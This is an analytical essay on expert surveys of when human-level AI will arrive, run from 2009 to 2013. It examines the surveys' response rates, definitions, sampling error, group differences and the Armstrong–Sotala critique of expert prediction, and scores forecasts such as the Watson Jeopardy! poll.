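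The form's eight questions covered the date of human-level AI, who would likely build it, its consequences, how closely it would resemble the brain, milestones that would show it was at most five years away, the respondent's field and prior interest, and a television quiz show. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 completed forms and put the response rate at about 41%, which implies a pool of about 85 people. Unlike the AGI-09 forms, these were anonymous, so follow-up questions were impossible.

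Eight respondents, fewer than a quarter of the total, worked in AI or robotics, eight in computer science or engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from business and from fields including physics, literature and sustainable development. Most had thought about the future of AI for some time, and the average response was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (had not thought about these issues at all) to 5 (a major research focus).

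AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* argues that such a group probably expects AI sooner than equally expert people elsewhere, because the conference was about AI's effects on the world. That description better fits a separate Oxford conference in December 2012, which PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* lists as part of a later Winter Intelligence event. The 2011 programme was broader, but the poll took place on its machine intelligence day, so the argument still has force. AI Impacts also thinks that the response rate limits nonresponse bias, which is generous given that about 50 of the 85 did not reply.

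Sandberg and Bostrom add that some participants came in groups that presumably shared views, so the 35 forms contain fewer than 35 independent opinions. Sandberg, posting as Anders3 in *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), wrote that the poll "doesn't prove anything in particular". He noted that its results fit those of AGI-09 and Klein's online survey, and suggested that people who answer such surveys have a similar mental model. If he was right, the agreement between the polls does little to confirm any of them.

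### The definition and the dates

Sandberg and Bostrom defined human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This definition is stricter than any of the first three AGI-09 milestones, because one machine must be able to do the work of a scientist, a negotiator and a schoolteacher. It leaves out physical work and sets no limit on cost, so a machine that could replace a lawyer at ten times the lawyer's salary would count.

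They also told respondents to assume that no global catastrophe halts progress. An unconditional forecast should therefore be somewhat later. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2050 on this assumption, but also sees a 10% chance that a catastrophe stops AI research before then. Her chance that the world avoids such a catastrophe and has HLMI by 2050 is

0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

or 45%. Her full forecast is slightly higher, because HLMI might arrive first and the catastrophe afterwards. The adjustment could be larger for later dates, given that the median participant in the 2008 poll put extinction alone at 19% by 2100. The assumption covers only catastrophes, however. Anyone who expected a ban, a long recession or a loss of interest to slow research should have allowed for it in the dates.

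| Chance of HLMI | Earliest answer | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest answer except "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

A quarter of respondents gave 2040 or earlier as the date by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, and a quarter gave 2080 or later. The median date for a 10% chance was 2028, which is still in the future as of October 2026.

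The median dates are 22 years apart at the lower end and 100 years apart at the upper end. Someone whose own answers matched all three medians would be giving HLMI an average chance of about 0.6% a year until 2028. If it had not arrived by then, the yearly chance from 2028 to 2050 would be

1 − (0.5/0.9)^(1/22) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6%, and from 2050 to 2150 it would fall to about 1.6%. The fall makes sense if she would take a long delay as a sign that the problem is harder than it looked.

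Two of the 35 respondents implied that HLMI is impossible. Three others implied that the chance of ever achieving it is between 50% and 90%, so they could give a date for a 50% chance but not for a 90% chance. Sandberg and Bostrom introduce their medians as the estimates of the "remaining responses", which suggests that they left out these five people. But they describe the latest dates as the maximum "besides 'Never'", which suggests that such answers were still in the data.

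If they did leave the five out, the published 90% median is too early, because "never" counts as the latest possible answer. The median of 30 answers lies between the 15th and the 16th, while the median of all 35 is the 18th. The 18th answer comes before the third quartile of the 30, so the corrected median would lie between 2150 and 2250. The 50% median would move less, if at all, since only two people had no 50% date and most respondents rounded their answers to the decade.

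The median of 2028 is weak evidence that the five were left out. Few people who round to the decade would write 2028, but it could be the average of 2025 and 2030, which is 2027.5, rounded up. A median is the average of the two middle answers when the number of forms is even, as it would be with 30.

### The expected developer

Respondents divided their probability among six possible makers of the first HLMI: industry, academia, the military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open-source project, and "other". They assigned the most probability to industry, academia and the military, with no statistically significant difference among the three. Under "other" they suggested the finance industry, a program written for a narrow task that accidentally turned out to be general, and an entry that Sandberg and Bostrom transcribe as "environmental bacterial".

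In 2026 companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build by far the most capable AI systems, largely because universities cannot afford the computing power. Governments buy these systems and argue about how to regulate them, but there is no public sign that any has built a comparable one.

The respondents who gave industry only a one-third chance may still be right, because their forecast concerned the first HLMI and no one has built it yet. One of them pointed out that government AI draws on industry and academia. Sandberg and Bostrom add that a state would presumably take over a breakthrough quickly if it seemed strategically important. But anyone who thought the three about equally likely in 2011 has good reason to give industry a much higher probability now.

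The categories also overlapped, and an organisation could move between them. The conference programme lists Hassabis as an academic, but a few months earlier he had co-founded DeepMind, a start-up that a respondent might have called a small independent group. Google bought it in 2014. A respondent who bet on a small group and another who bet on industry could both have been thinking of DeepMind.

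### Consequences and resemblance to the brain

Respondents also assigned probabilities to five categories of ultimate consequences of human-level and more capable machines, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". They gave the two extremes more weight than the middle.

That pattern can arise in two ways. If half of a group gives 80% to an extremely good outcome and 10% to an extremely bad one, and the other half does the reverse, the average is 45% for each extreme, the same as if every member had given 45% to both. Sandberg and Bostrom, who had the individual forms, found that many respondents gave strong weight to both extremes, rather than the group splitting into optimists and pessimists.

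This combination of views is reasonable because a machine that could do nearly all intellectual work would probably change the world so much that a neutral result is hard to imagine. Whether the change would be good depends on things that nobody knew in 2011, such as whether people could control the machine. One participant thought that extremely good and extremely bad consequences might coexist, with great benefits and an extraordinary need for control. Like the answers to the AGI-09 question on harm, these answers are not comparable with the 5% for extinction by AI in the 2008 poll.

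Thirty-two people answered a question about how closely the first HLMI would resemble the human brain. Eight chose whole brain emulation, copying a brain's structure in software. Twelve expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and twelve expected a completely artificial one, as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird.

Sandberg and Bostrom say that this result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. A chi-squared test comparing the three counts with an even split of 10.7 each gives a p-value of about 0.61. This means that if opinion were evenly divided among all the people the sample might represent, about 61% of samples would be at least this uneven by chance. But a sample of 32 answers could also fail to reveal a clear preference. If 16 people had chosen one option and eight had chosen each of the others, the p-value would have been 0.14, still above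 the usual threshold of 0.05.

If one of today's neural networks became the first HLMI, respondents could disagree about whether it was brain-inspired or completely artificial. Its basic units would be loosely modelled on brain cells, but the way developers train such networks owes much less to biology.

### Whether Watson would win at *Jeopardy!*

Only one question would be settled within weeks. It asked how likely IBM's computer Watson was to win the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against the show's two most successful contestants, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. IBM had built Watson, which answers questions in ordinary English, for this contest, and the programmes were due to air from 14 to 16 February. Respondents gave a median probability of 64.5% and a mean of 60.32%, with answers from 30% to 90%.

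Watson won easily. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* gives the final scores as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

Respondents had some evidence to go on, because Watson had beaten both men in a short practice round in front of journalists three days before the poll (Associated Press 2011). One respondent confused this with the real match and wrote that Watson had already won. This happened to be true, because the contestants had recorded the televised games on 14 January, two days before the poll, but everyone involved kept the result secret. The early recording does not affect how one should judge the answers, because a probability can describe ignorance about a fixed fact as well as about the future.

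IBM had better evidence but was not sharing it. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) report in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* that Watson won 39 of its last 55 practice games against strong former champions, or 70.9%. Jennings and Rutter were better than most of those opponents, which was a reason for a lower estimate. The television match added up the scores from two games, which reduces the role of luck and so favours the strongest player. Someone who knew the practice record might have put Watson's chance of winning at about 70%, not far from the respondents' median.

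The public seems to have been less sure. According to *IBM Puts Supercomputer In 'Jeopardy!'* (Berwald, 2011), 53% of voters in a poll on IBM's website expected Watson to win. But this figure doesn't measure how likely voters thought a win was. If every voter had put Watson's chance at 55%, all of them would have voted for Watson.

### The Brier score

A common measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. For a single event with two possible outcomes, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For the respondents' median, the score is

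(0.645 − 1)² ≈ 0.126

A person who knows nothing and answers 50%, as if tossing a coin, scores 0.25 whatever happens.

| Chance given to Watson | Score after Watson's win | Score if Watson had lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (lowest answer) | 0.490 | 0.090 |
| 50% (coin flip) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 60.32% (mean) | 0.157 | 0.364 |
| 64.5% (median) | 0.126 | 0.416 |
| 90% (highest answer) | 0.010 | 0.810 |

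Because the difference is squared, respondents get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A respondent who believes that Watson has a 64.5% chance of winning has an expected score of 0.229 if she says so. If she claims 90% to look bold, she will score 0.010 if Watson wins and 0.810 if it loses, and her expected score worsens to 0.294.

The median did better than a coin flip, but this is very little evidence of how well calibrated the respondents were. The person who answered 90% has the best score on the list but may simply have been reckless. If Watson had lost, the same median, reached by the same reasoning, would have scored worse than a coin flip.

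Watson's win is only weak evidence that the respondents were well calibrated. If they were, events they gave a 64.5% chance would happen 64.5% of the time; if they were overconfident, such events might happen only half the time. Someone who considered these two possibilities equally likely before the match should afterwards give the first a probability of 0.645/(0.645 + 0.5), or about 56%. It would take about 90 separate questions at that level of confidence to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart with an ordinary significance test. Thirty-five answers to one question cannot replace them, because they all depend on a single result. Even a long record of forecasting quiz matches a month ahead would be a poor guide to someone's judgement about 2050.

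### Correlations between the answers

Sandberg and Bostrom also used correlation coefficients to check whether answers to different questions were related. These coefficients run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. The form provides 17 variables: three dates, six possible developers, five kinds of consequence, and one each for resemblance to the brain, prior interest and Watson.

With that many variables, some correlations will look significant by accident. At the usual 5% level, about one test in twenty finds a relation where none exists. The number of pairs among 17 variables is

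17 × 16 / 2 = 136

so one should expect about seven false alarms. Sandberg and Bostrom give 120 pairs and six false alarms, but 120 is the number of pairs among 16 variables.

To limit false positives, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold for each pair from 0.05 to about 0.0004 whether one divides by 120 or 136, so the miscount makes almost no difference. With 35 respondents, a correlation must be about 0.57 or stronger to pass.

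Three correlations remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who gave later dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI also gave more probability to a neutral outcome (a correlation of 0.8). Those who gave more probability to an open-source developer gave more to an extremely good outcome (0.64), and those who gave more to an "other" developer gave more to a neutral one (0.66). The correction reduces the risk of chance findings, but a few unusual responses could still have a large influence on the results. Half of the 10% dates fell between 2020 and 2030, while the latest was 2080. If the person who wrote 2080 also thought a neutral outcome very likely, that response alone could account for much of the 0.8 correlation.

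A test this strict also misses many real correlations. If two answers had a true correlation of 0.4, which most social scientists would find interesting, the test would detect it in a sample of 35 only about one time in ten.

### Differences between fields

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the respondents into philosophers, AI and robotics researchers, other computer scientists and software engineers, and people from general academia and business. They compared the groups using analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than the variation within groups would predict. They found no significant differences in who respondents expected to develop AI, what type of AI they expected, what consequences they expected, their prior interest, or the chance they gave Watson of winning. Merging the groups into technical and non-technical did not change this result. They concluded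 that participants' views "did not link strongly to their formal background".

The dates are not on that list, so the poll is poor evidence that AI researchers and philosophers expected HLMI at the same time. A test can also fail to detect a sizeable difference between groups this small. On Watson, the median philosopher gave 50% and the median respondent from general academia and business gave 70%, yet the difference was not significant. The answers ranged from 30% to 90%, so a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of 15 points is plausible. With that spread, a comparison of six philosophers with about 13 others would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap only if the gap were more than 20 points.

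Sandberg and Bostrom did not compare the groups' dates, but the same arithmetic would have applied. The middle half of the 50% dates spanned 40 years, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 30 years, ignoring the most extreme answers. Even with the respondents merged into two groups of 16 and 19, AI and computer researchers would have had to expect HLMI almost 30 years earlier or later than everyone else for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

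## The polls of 2011–2012 and the effect of who was asked

James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed two questions to people who had attended AGI-11, the August 2011 conference for researchers working on AGI. Barrat, a film-maker, later wrote a book about the dangers of AGI. The conference had more than 200 registrations, and 60 people replied, a response rate of under 30%.

According to *AGI-11 survey* (Mills, 2018), the first question was when AGI, "however I define it", would be "effectively implemented". Participants could choose before 2030, 2030–2049, 2050–2099, after 2100 or never. Nearly half chose before 2030, and nearly 90% expected AGI before 2100. The median answer therefore probably fell between 2030 and 2049, a period that also includes the AGI-09 median of 2040 for passing the Turing test.

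Letting participants use their own definition avoided arguments about wording, but it makes the answers hard to combine. Someone who pictured a competent household robot and someone who pictured a machine better than any living scientist could both tick "before 2030" while expecting very different rates of AI progress. The form also did not specify how confident participants had to be to choose a period.

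The second question asked participants to mark as true or false that AGI would be a net positive event for humankind, and about 85% answered "true". Someone who thought a good outcome 55% likely would have given the same answer as someone who thought it 99% likely, so the 85% is not an estimate of how likely a good outcome is. Many participants complained in their comments that the form offered too few options or the wrong ones. Sixteen months later, Müller and Bostrom asked people at another AGI conference for probabilities instead. Their answers were much less optimistic than 85% sounds, averaging 53% for good outcomes and 36% for bad ones.

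### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

That question was part of a larger poll that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran online between November 2012 and spring 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because they thought "human-level intelligence" provoked resistance and phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" would associate the questionnaire with one camp.

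Müller and Bostrom approached four groups. The first was people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. They mostly did theoretical work, and many doubted that progress would be easy. The second was people who had attended two Oxford conferences in December 2012, on AGI and on its impacts. They mostly did technical work and wanted the field to pursue general intelligence again. The third was members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living AI authors Müller and Bostrom could find, who were mostly senior and often American.

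PT-AI, the website of the Thessaloniki conference, gives the medians for each group. The last column shows the median chance that machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom call this level of ability superintelligence.

| Group | Replies | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
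| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| *All* | *170 of 549 (31%)* | *2022* | *2040* | *2075* | *75%* |

Some people belonged to more than one group. They received the questionnaire once, but Müller and Bostrom counted their answers in every group they belonged to, so the 170 responses come from somewhat fewer than 170 people.

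The combined median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI is 2040, although three of the four groups had medians of 2048 or later. Without the AGI conference-goers, the combined median would lie between 2048 and 2050, because it can't fall outside the range of the group medians. The AGI conference-goers made up 20% of the people approached but 42% of those who answered, because 65% of them replied, compared with 22% of everyone else.

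The combined median is 2040, the same as the earliest group median, rather than a date between 2040 and 2050, probably because people answer in round numbers. For the median of 170 answers to be 2040, about 86 people must have given that year or an earlier one. Such answers from 44 of the 72 AGI conference-goers and 42 of the 98 others would be enough, even though most of the others would have given a later year.

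The effect on the superintelligence question was larger. The combined median of 75% is well above the 50–60% that the other three groups gave. Consider a person whose own answers match those of the most-cited authors, with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within the next 30 years. By 2080 she sees a chance of superintelligence of at least

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

or 25%. Someone who matches the AGI group sees a chance of at least 45% by 2070.

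The groups also disagreed about harm. Müller and Bostrom report an average chance of 31% that HLMI turns out bad or extremely bad for humanity, and describe this as about one in three. The average was 36% in the AGI group and 35% among the philosophers and theorists, but only 21% among the most-cited authors and 19% in the Greek association. A reader who wanted the opinion of established technical researchers should say one in five. (On this question the paper is a better source than the website, where the five average probabilities add up to 110%.)

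A copying error has hidden some of these differences. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* and its catalogue of surveys both list the most-cited authors' dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the medians for all groups combined. Readers who rely on either page will conclude that the most-cited researchers expected HLMI as early as the AGI enthusiasts did, although their median was ten years later.

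### Enthusiasm and relevant knowledge

The AGI group may have given an earlier date because its members were more enthusiastic or because they knew more. Sam Freed, a respondent from Sussex University, wrote in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* that he would not be in the field of human-like AI if he were not "strongly optimistic about the foreseeable future". If many people join the field because they are already optimistic, a poll of its members mostly measures that optimism. Mark Bishop, another respondent, suspected that the whole sample was too optimistic because it did not draw widely enough on engineers who work in AI.

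On the other hand, people who work on general intelligence have thought about it more than anyone else. A researcher may collect thousands of citations for a method of scheduling or image analysis without asking what a general system would need. The most-cited authors were also older than the average academic and had earned their citations for work from earlier decades. Not everyone in the AGI group was optimistic, either. Robert Wenzel, who attended the 2012 conference and had been to several in the 1990s, wrote that he saw no significant progress between them.

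Two other answers suggest that the groups differed in more than their knowledge of AI techniques. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the AGI group chose whole brain emulation and none of the most-cited authors did. Emulation depends on brain scanning and neuroscience, in which neither group specialised. The superintelligence question assumed that HLMI already existed, so knowing how hard it is to build was little help, yet the groups were furthest apart on this question, at 90% and 50%. The AGI group probably included many people who already accepted the argument that a machine of human ability would soon improve itself.

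These respondents gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, three times the most-cited authors' 8%, so "enthusiasm" is also a misleading word for their views. Many of them had attended a conference on the risks of AGI. They seem to have shared a conviction that AGI would matter enormously, for good or ill, and such a conviction can make early dates more believable.

Evidence from outside the poll also suggests that AGI researchers expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* compares public predictions made since 2000 and finds an 18-year gap between the two groups' medians. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap at about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty between the least optimistic. Some of the difference may reflect when the predictions were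 made, since they span more than a decade.

People with no professional knowledge of AI can also give early dates. In a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which AI Impacts include in their catalogue, the median 50% date was 2061 among 200 AI experts and 2065 among 101 robotics experts. Among 548 non-experts, who were readers of an online article about a poker-playing program, it was 2039, almost the same as the AGI group's date.

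The AGI group's dates may deserve some extra weight because its members had considered the question, but not the 42% they received through the number of members who replied. Judging by this poll, the other three groups' dates of 2048–2050 better summarize what AI researchers and theorists thought in 2012 and 2013.

### People who did not answer

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s and was a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, refused to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", he told Müller and Bostrom, who quote him as typical of the people their results might miss. Tom Ziemke responded but complained that most of the questions made sense only to people who believed HLMI was possible.

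Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails to 28 randomly chosen non-respondents, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the group of most-cited authors, urging them to reply. Three did. The two from the most-cited group gave 50% dates about 25 years before their group's median. The philosophy participant gave a date decades after that group's median but before its mean, which a few very distant dates had raised. Müller and Bostrom conclude that they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later. But three conflicting answers could hardly support any conclusion, and the 25 people who still did not reply may have been the most sceptical.

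If all 71 non-respondents among the 100 most-cited authors had answered "never", the group's median would be "never", and if they had all answered 2020, it would be 2020. Whenever fewer than half of a group reply, the replies set no limit on the group's median. The AGI group is the only one in the table without this problem. The median of its 111 members must lie between the 17th and 56th of its 72 answers, ordered from earliest to latest, whatever the other 39 members thought.

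Sceptics who did answer may also have had trouble recording their view. Müller and Bostrom report that 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, said no research method would ever contribute to HLMI. All of them should have ticked "never" when asked by what year HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing, but only two people did. Perhaps most of them skipped the question about dates or did not mean their answer about methods literally.

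Seven respondents ticked "never" for a 50% chance and 28 for a 90% chance. According to PT-AI, these answers were left out of the averages. If Müller and Bostrom also left them out of the medians, the combined 90% date of 2075 is too early, as in the 2011 poll, because the true median would be about 60% of the way through the 142 dated answers instead of halfway.

### Sampling error

Even without these problems, a small sample gives only a rough idea of what a larger group thinks. For a median, one can calculate how rough with nothing more than coin tosses. Suppose 21 people are a random sample of a field. Each answer is equally likely to fall before or after the field's true median, like heads and tails. The true median lies before the sixth-earliest answer only if five or fewer of the 21 fall before it, and the chance of five or fewer heads in 21 tosses is

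(1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 + 5,985 + 20,349) / 2^21 ≈ 0.013

The chance that the population median lies after the sixteenth answer is the same, which leaves the 97% interval already given for AGI-09. That interval covers half the answers. Larger samples give narrower intervals, but the width shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

| Poll | Answers | Interval for the true median | Probability | Share of answers in the interval |
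|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | 21 | 6th to 16th | 97.3% | 52% |
| Most-cited authors, 2013 | 29 | 9th to 21st | 97.6% | 45% |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | 12th to 24th | 95.9% | 37% |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 | 27th to 46th | 97.5% | 28% |

For the Winter Intelligence poll, the interval fits inside the middle half of the answers, which ran from 2040 to 2080. The true median could therefore be a decade earlier than the published median of 2050, or two decades later. Halving the width of such an interval takes about four times as many respondents.

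With intervals this wide, chance could explain a ten-year difference between groups of 72 and 29. Chance is less likely to explain why all three other groups, with 98 answers between them, gave later dates than the AGI conference-goers.

None of the polls drew a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger than the table shows. If people at AGI conferences expect HLMI ten years earlier than the rest of the field, polling 7,200 of them instead of 72 would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be ten years earlier than what the rest of the field expects.

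The polls also can't simply be added together, because their samples overlap, and similar dates from several polls are less impressive when some of the same people answered them. Müller and Bostrom mention a significant overlap between the AGI-09 participants and the Oxford group of 2011. Ted Goertzel, who had helped to run the AGI-09 assessment, commented on the poll of 2012–2013. The organisers overlapped too. According to *agi 11 conference mountain view 3 7 august 2011*, a page about that event, its organisers included Bruce Klein, who had run the online poll of 2007, and Randal Koene, who had spoken at the Oxford conference that January.

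### Definitions and question formats

Müller and Bostrom's definition is easier to satisfy than the one in the 2011 poll, which required a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks. "Most" professions might mean 51% of them, and the machine would only have to match a typical member of each profession. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have said whether they meant most professions or the professions most people work in. The second reading could require far fewer abilities, since a large share of people work in a fairly small number of occupations.

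Respondents noticed other gaps in the definition. One pointed out that the target gets harder if "nuclear fission researcher" and hundreds of similar specialities count as separate professions rather than as one profession called "scientist". The same respondent wondered whether a system built for one profession would count, in which case machines might already have reached HLMI. Caspar Bowden asked whether the definition required robots, because a program could work as an ordinary accountant but not as a tennis player. Bishop thought machines might match people in several separate professions but never in most professions at once, and said he had to answer "never" if the definition required the latter.

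Later surveys of AI researchers show how large such effects can be. Since 2016 AI Impacts have asked some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. They call the first HLMI, giving that term a third definition, and the second full automation of labour. An occupation is a complicated task, or a collection of tasks, so full automation should become possible no later than HLMI. The forum post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* lists the median dates by which researchers gave each a 50% chance of being possible.

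| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These surveys had hundreds or thousands of respondents, so sampling error can't explain the differences. The question about occupations came with questions about particular jobs, which may have led people to think about the last job a machine would take over and everything that could delay it. The phrase "every task" is more abstract and brings fewer obstacles to mind.

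In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, at least, the wording of a question affected the answers far more than which researchers were asked. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* notes that the 2022 survey repeated the 2016 wording and that only about 6% of its respondents had taken part before. The median for every task still moved by only one year over those six years. Two versions of nearly the same question, asked in the same year, produced medians a century apart.

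Answers can also depend on whether the organiser names the probability or the year. A poll can ask by what year HLMI has a 50% chance of existing, or how likely it is to exist by 2050. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used both forms and found that people who assigned probabilities to given years implied later dates, although the two forms should produce matching answers. The AGI-09 assessment, the 2011 poll and Müller and Bostrom's poll all asked for years. Their medians would probably have been later had they asked for probabilities.

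The order of questions could also have affected the answers. Müller and Bostrom asked about research approaches first because they wanted respondents to consider what HLMI would require before estimating when it would arrive. But a list of more than a dozen promising methods might also make success seem closer, just as a list of possible disasters can make disaster seem more likely. No comparison group answered without the list, so the size and direction of this effect are unknown.

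For these reasons, later and larger surveys do not directly test the conference polls. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a late-2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, ten to twenty years later than the polls of 2009–2013. The survey asked about machines that can do all or almost all of the tasks people can do now, which is a higher bar than doing most professions at a typical level. Some of the difference must come from who was asked and some from the definition, but nobody has asked both groups the same question.

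### Whether expertise helps to date AI

Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala raised a more basic objection while Müller and Bostrom were preparing their poll. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), they argue that nobody should expect experts to be good at predicting when AI will arrive. They draw on psychological research which found that how well experts judge depends mainly on the kind of task. Experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts, can analyse them objectively and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained, whereas someone who predicted in 2012 that AI would arrive in 2045 may wait decades to find out.

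Armstrong and Sotala found that only one of the ten features on their list clearly favours predictions about AI, namely that people expect and tolerate some errors. They also distinguish goals that need only hard work and money from goals that need new insights. Managers can estimate fairly well how long a large engineering project will take, at least if they are not running it. Mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody can predict when the necessary idea will come. Many AGI-09 participants thought that AGI depended on theoretical breakthroughs, which, if true, gave them good reason to distrust their own predicted dates.

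To test the argument, Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

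They also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected the idea because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated it in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, giving a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. The finding rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and had taken "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert.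 As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others were counted as experts for some predictions and as non-experts for others, depending on whether they had given reasons for the prediction.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the type of person who made them.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
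| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. He still saw a tendency to favour dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except the last. The tendency is weak among AI researchers outside AGI, since almost as many of them chose dates more than 75 years away.

Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title as Grace's. He argued that the broader conclusion still holds, because experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and the correction doesn't affect the psychological research. He is right that the correction doesn't show that the experts' predictions are reliable. It shows that AI researchers predict different dates from other people, but selection could produce those differences even if the researchers' dates were no more accurate.

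However, Sotala's first two points are weaker than they look. By 2012, only predictions of an early date could have failed, so the failures are weak evidence about people who expected AI in 2060. Reducing each prediction to one year also exaggerates the disagreement. A person whose 50% date is 2040 and a person whose 50% date is 2090 may both think AI could easily arrive in 2060. They disagree about the odds, but neither would be surprised if the other's date turned out to be closer.

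The collection also consists largely of published statements by people who chose to make a prediction. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such people may not be typical of their fields, and cite Michie's 1972 poll as one sign of this. The polls of 2009–2013 support this suspicion, since their median dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI were 27 to 39 years ahead, later than the 16–25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found to be the most common prediction.

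The argument from psychology applies to the polls, and may apply more strongly to them than to published predictions. Armstrong and Sotala thought experts could improve their predictions by breaking the problem into parts or building an explicit model, but Müller and Bostrom told the most-cited authors that the whole questionnaire would take only a few minutes. One anonymous respondent wrote that choosing dates had become more difficult "in light of Armstrong's recent work". Respondents could express that doubt on the form only by widening the gap between their 10% and 90% dates.

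## The AI timing estimates and AI progress up to 2026

By October 2026, none of the 50% dates from the polls of 2009–2013 had passed. The earliest is 2030, for third-grade schoolwork, and the rest fall between 2040 and 2050. But some of the events may already have happened, and an early arrival would be evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

### Judging a forecast before its date

A respondent who gives a 10% date of 2020 and a 50% date of 2040 has also told us roughly what she expects for the years in between. The simplest assumption is that her probability rises in a straight line. For the Turing test, her chance of a pass by 2025 is then

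10% + 40% × (2025 − 2020)/(2040 − 2020) = 20%

The same method gives the other figures in the table, which uses the AGI-09 medians that Sandberg and Bostrom list. The last column instead assumes that the yearly chance of the event, given that it has not yet happened, stays constant between the two dates.

| Milestone | 10% date | 50% date | Chance by | Straight line | Constant yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
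| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2025 | 20% | 22% |
| Third grade | 2020 | 2030 | 2026 | 34% | 37% |
| Nobel science | 2020 | 2045 | 2026 | 20% | 22% |

The two methods give similar results. A respondent's real curve could have bent more sharply. The AGI-09 form also collected 25% dates, which would help to show this, but AI Impacts gives only the 10%, 50% and 90% medians. Whatever the curve's shape, anyone with these dates must have put the chance between 10% and 50%. However, the median 10% and 50% dates may come from different people.

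When an event arrives, it favours people who gave it a higher chance over people who gave it a lower one. Take one forecaster who gave a milestone a 20% chance by 2025 and another who gave it 5%, and suppose we trusted them equally beforehand. If the milestone arrives in time, our trust in the first should rise to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8

or 80%. If it does not arrive, our trust in the first should fall only to about 46%. An early arrival is much stronger evidence than a few uneventful years. By the same reasoning, a third person who gave 60% gains more than either of them, and one who answered "never" is refuted.

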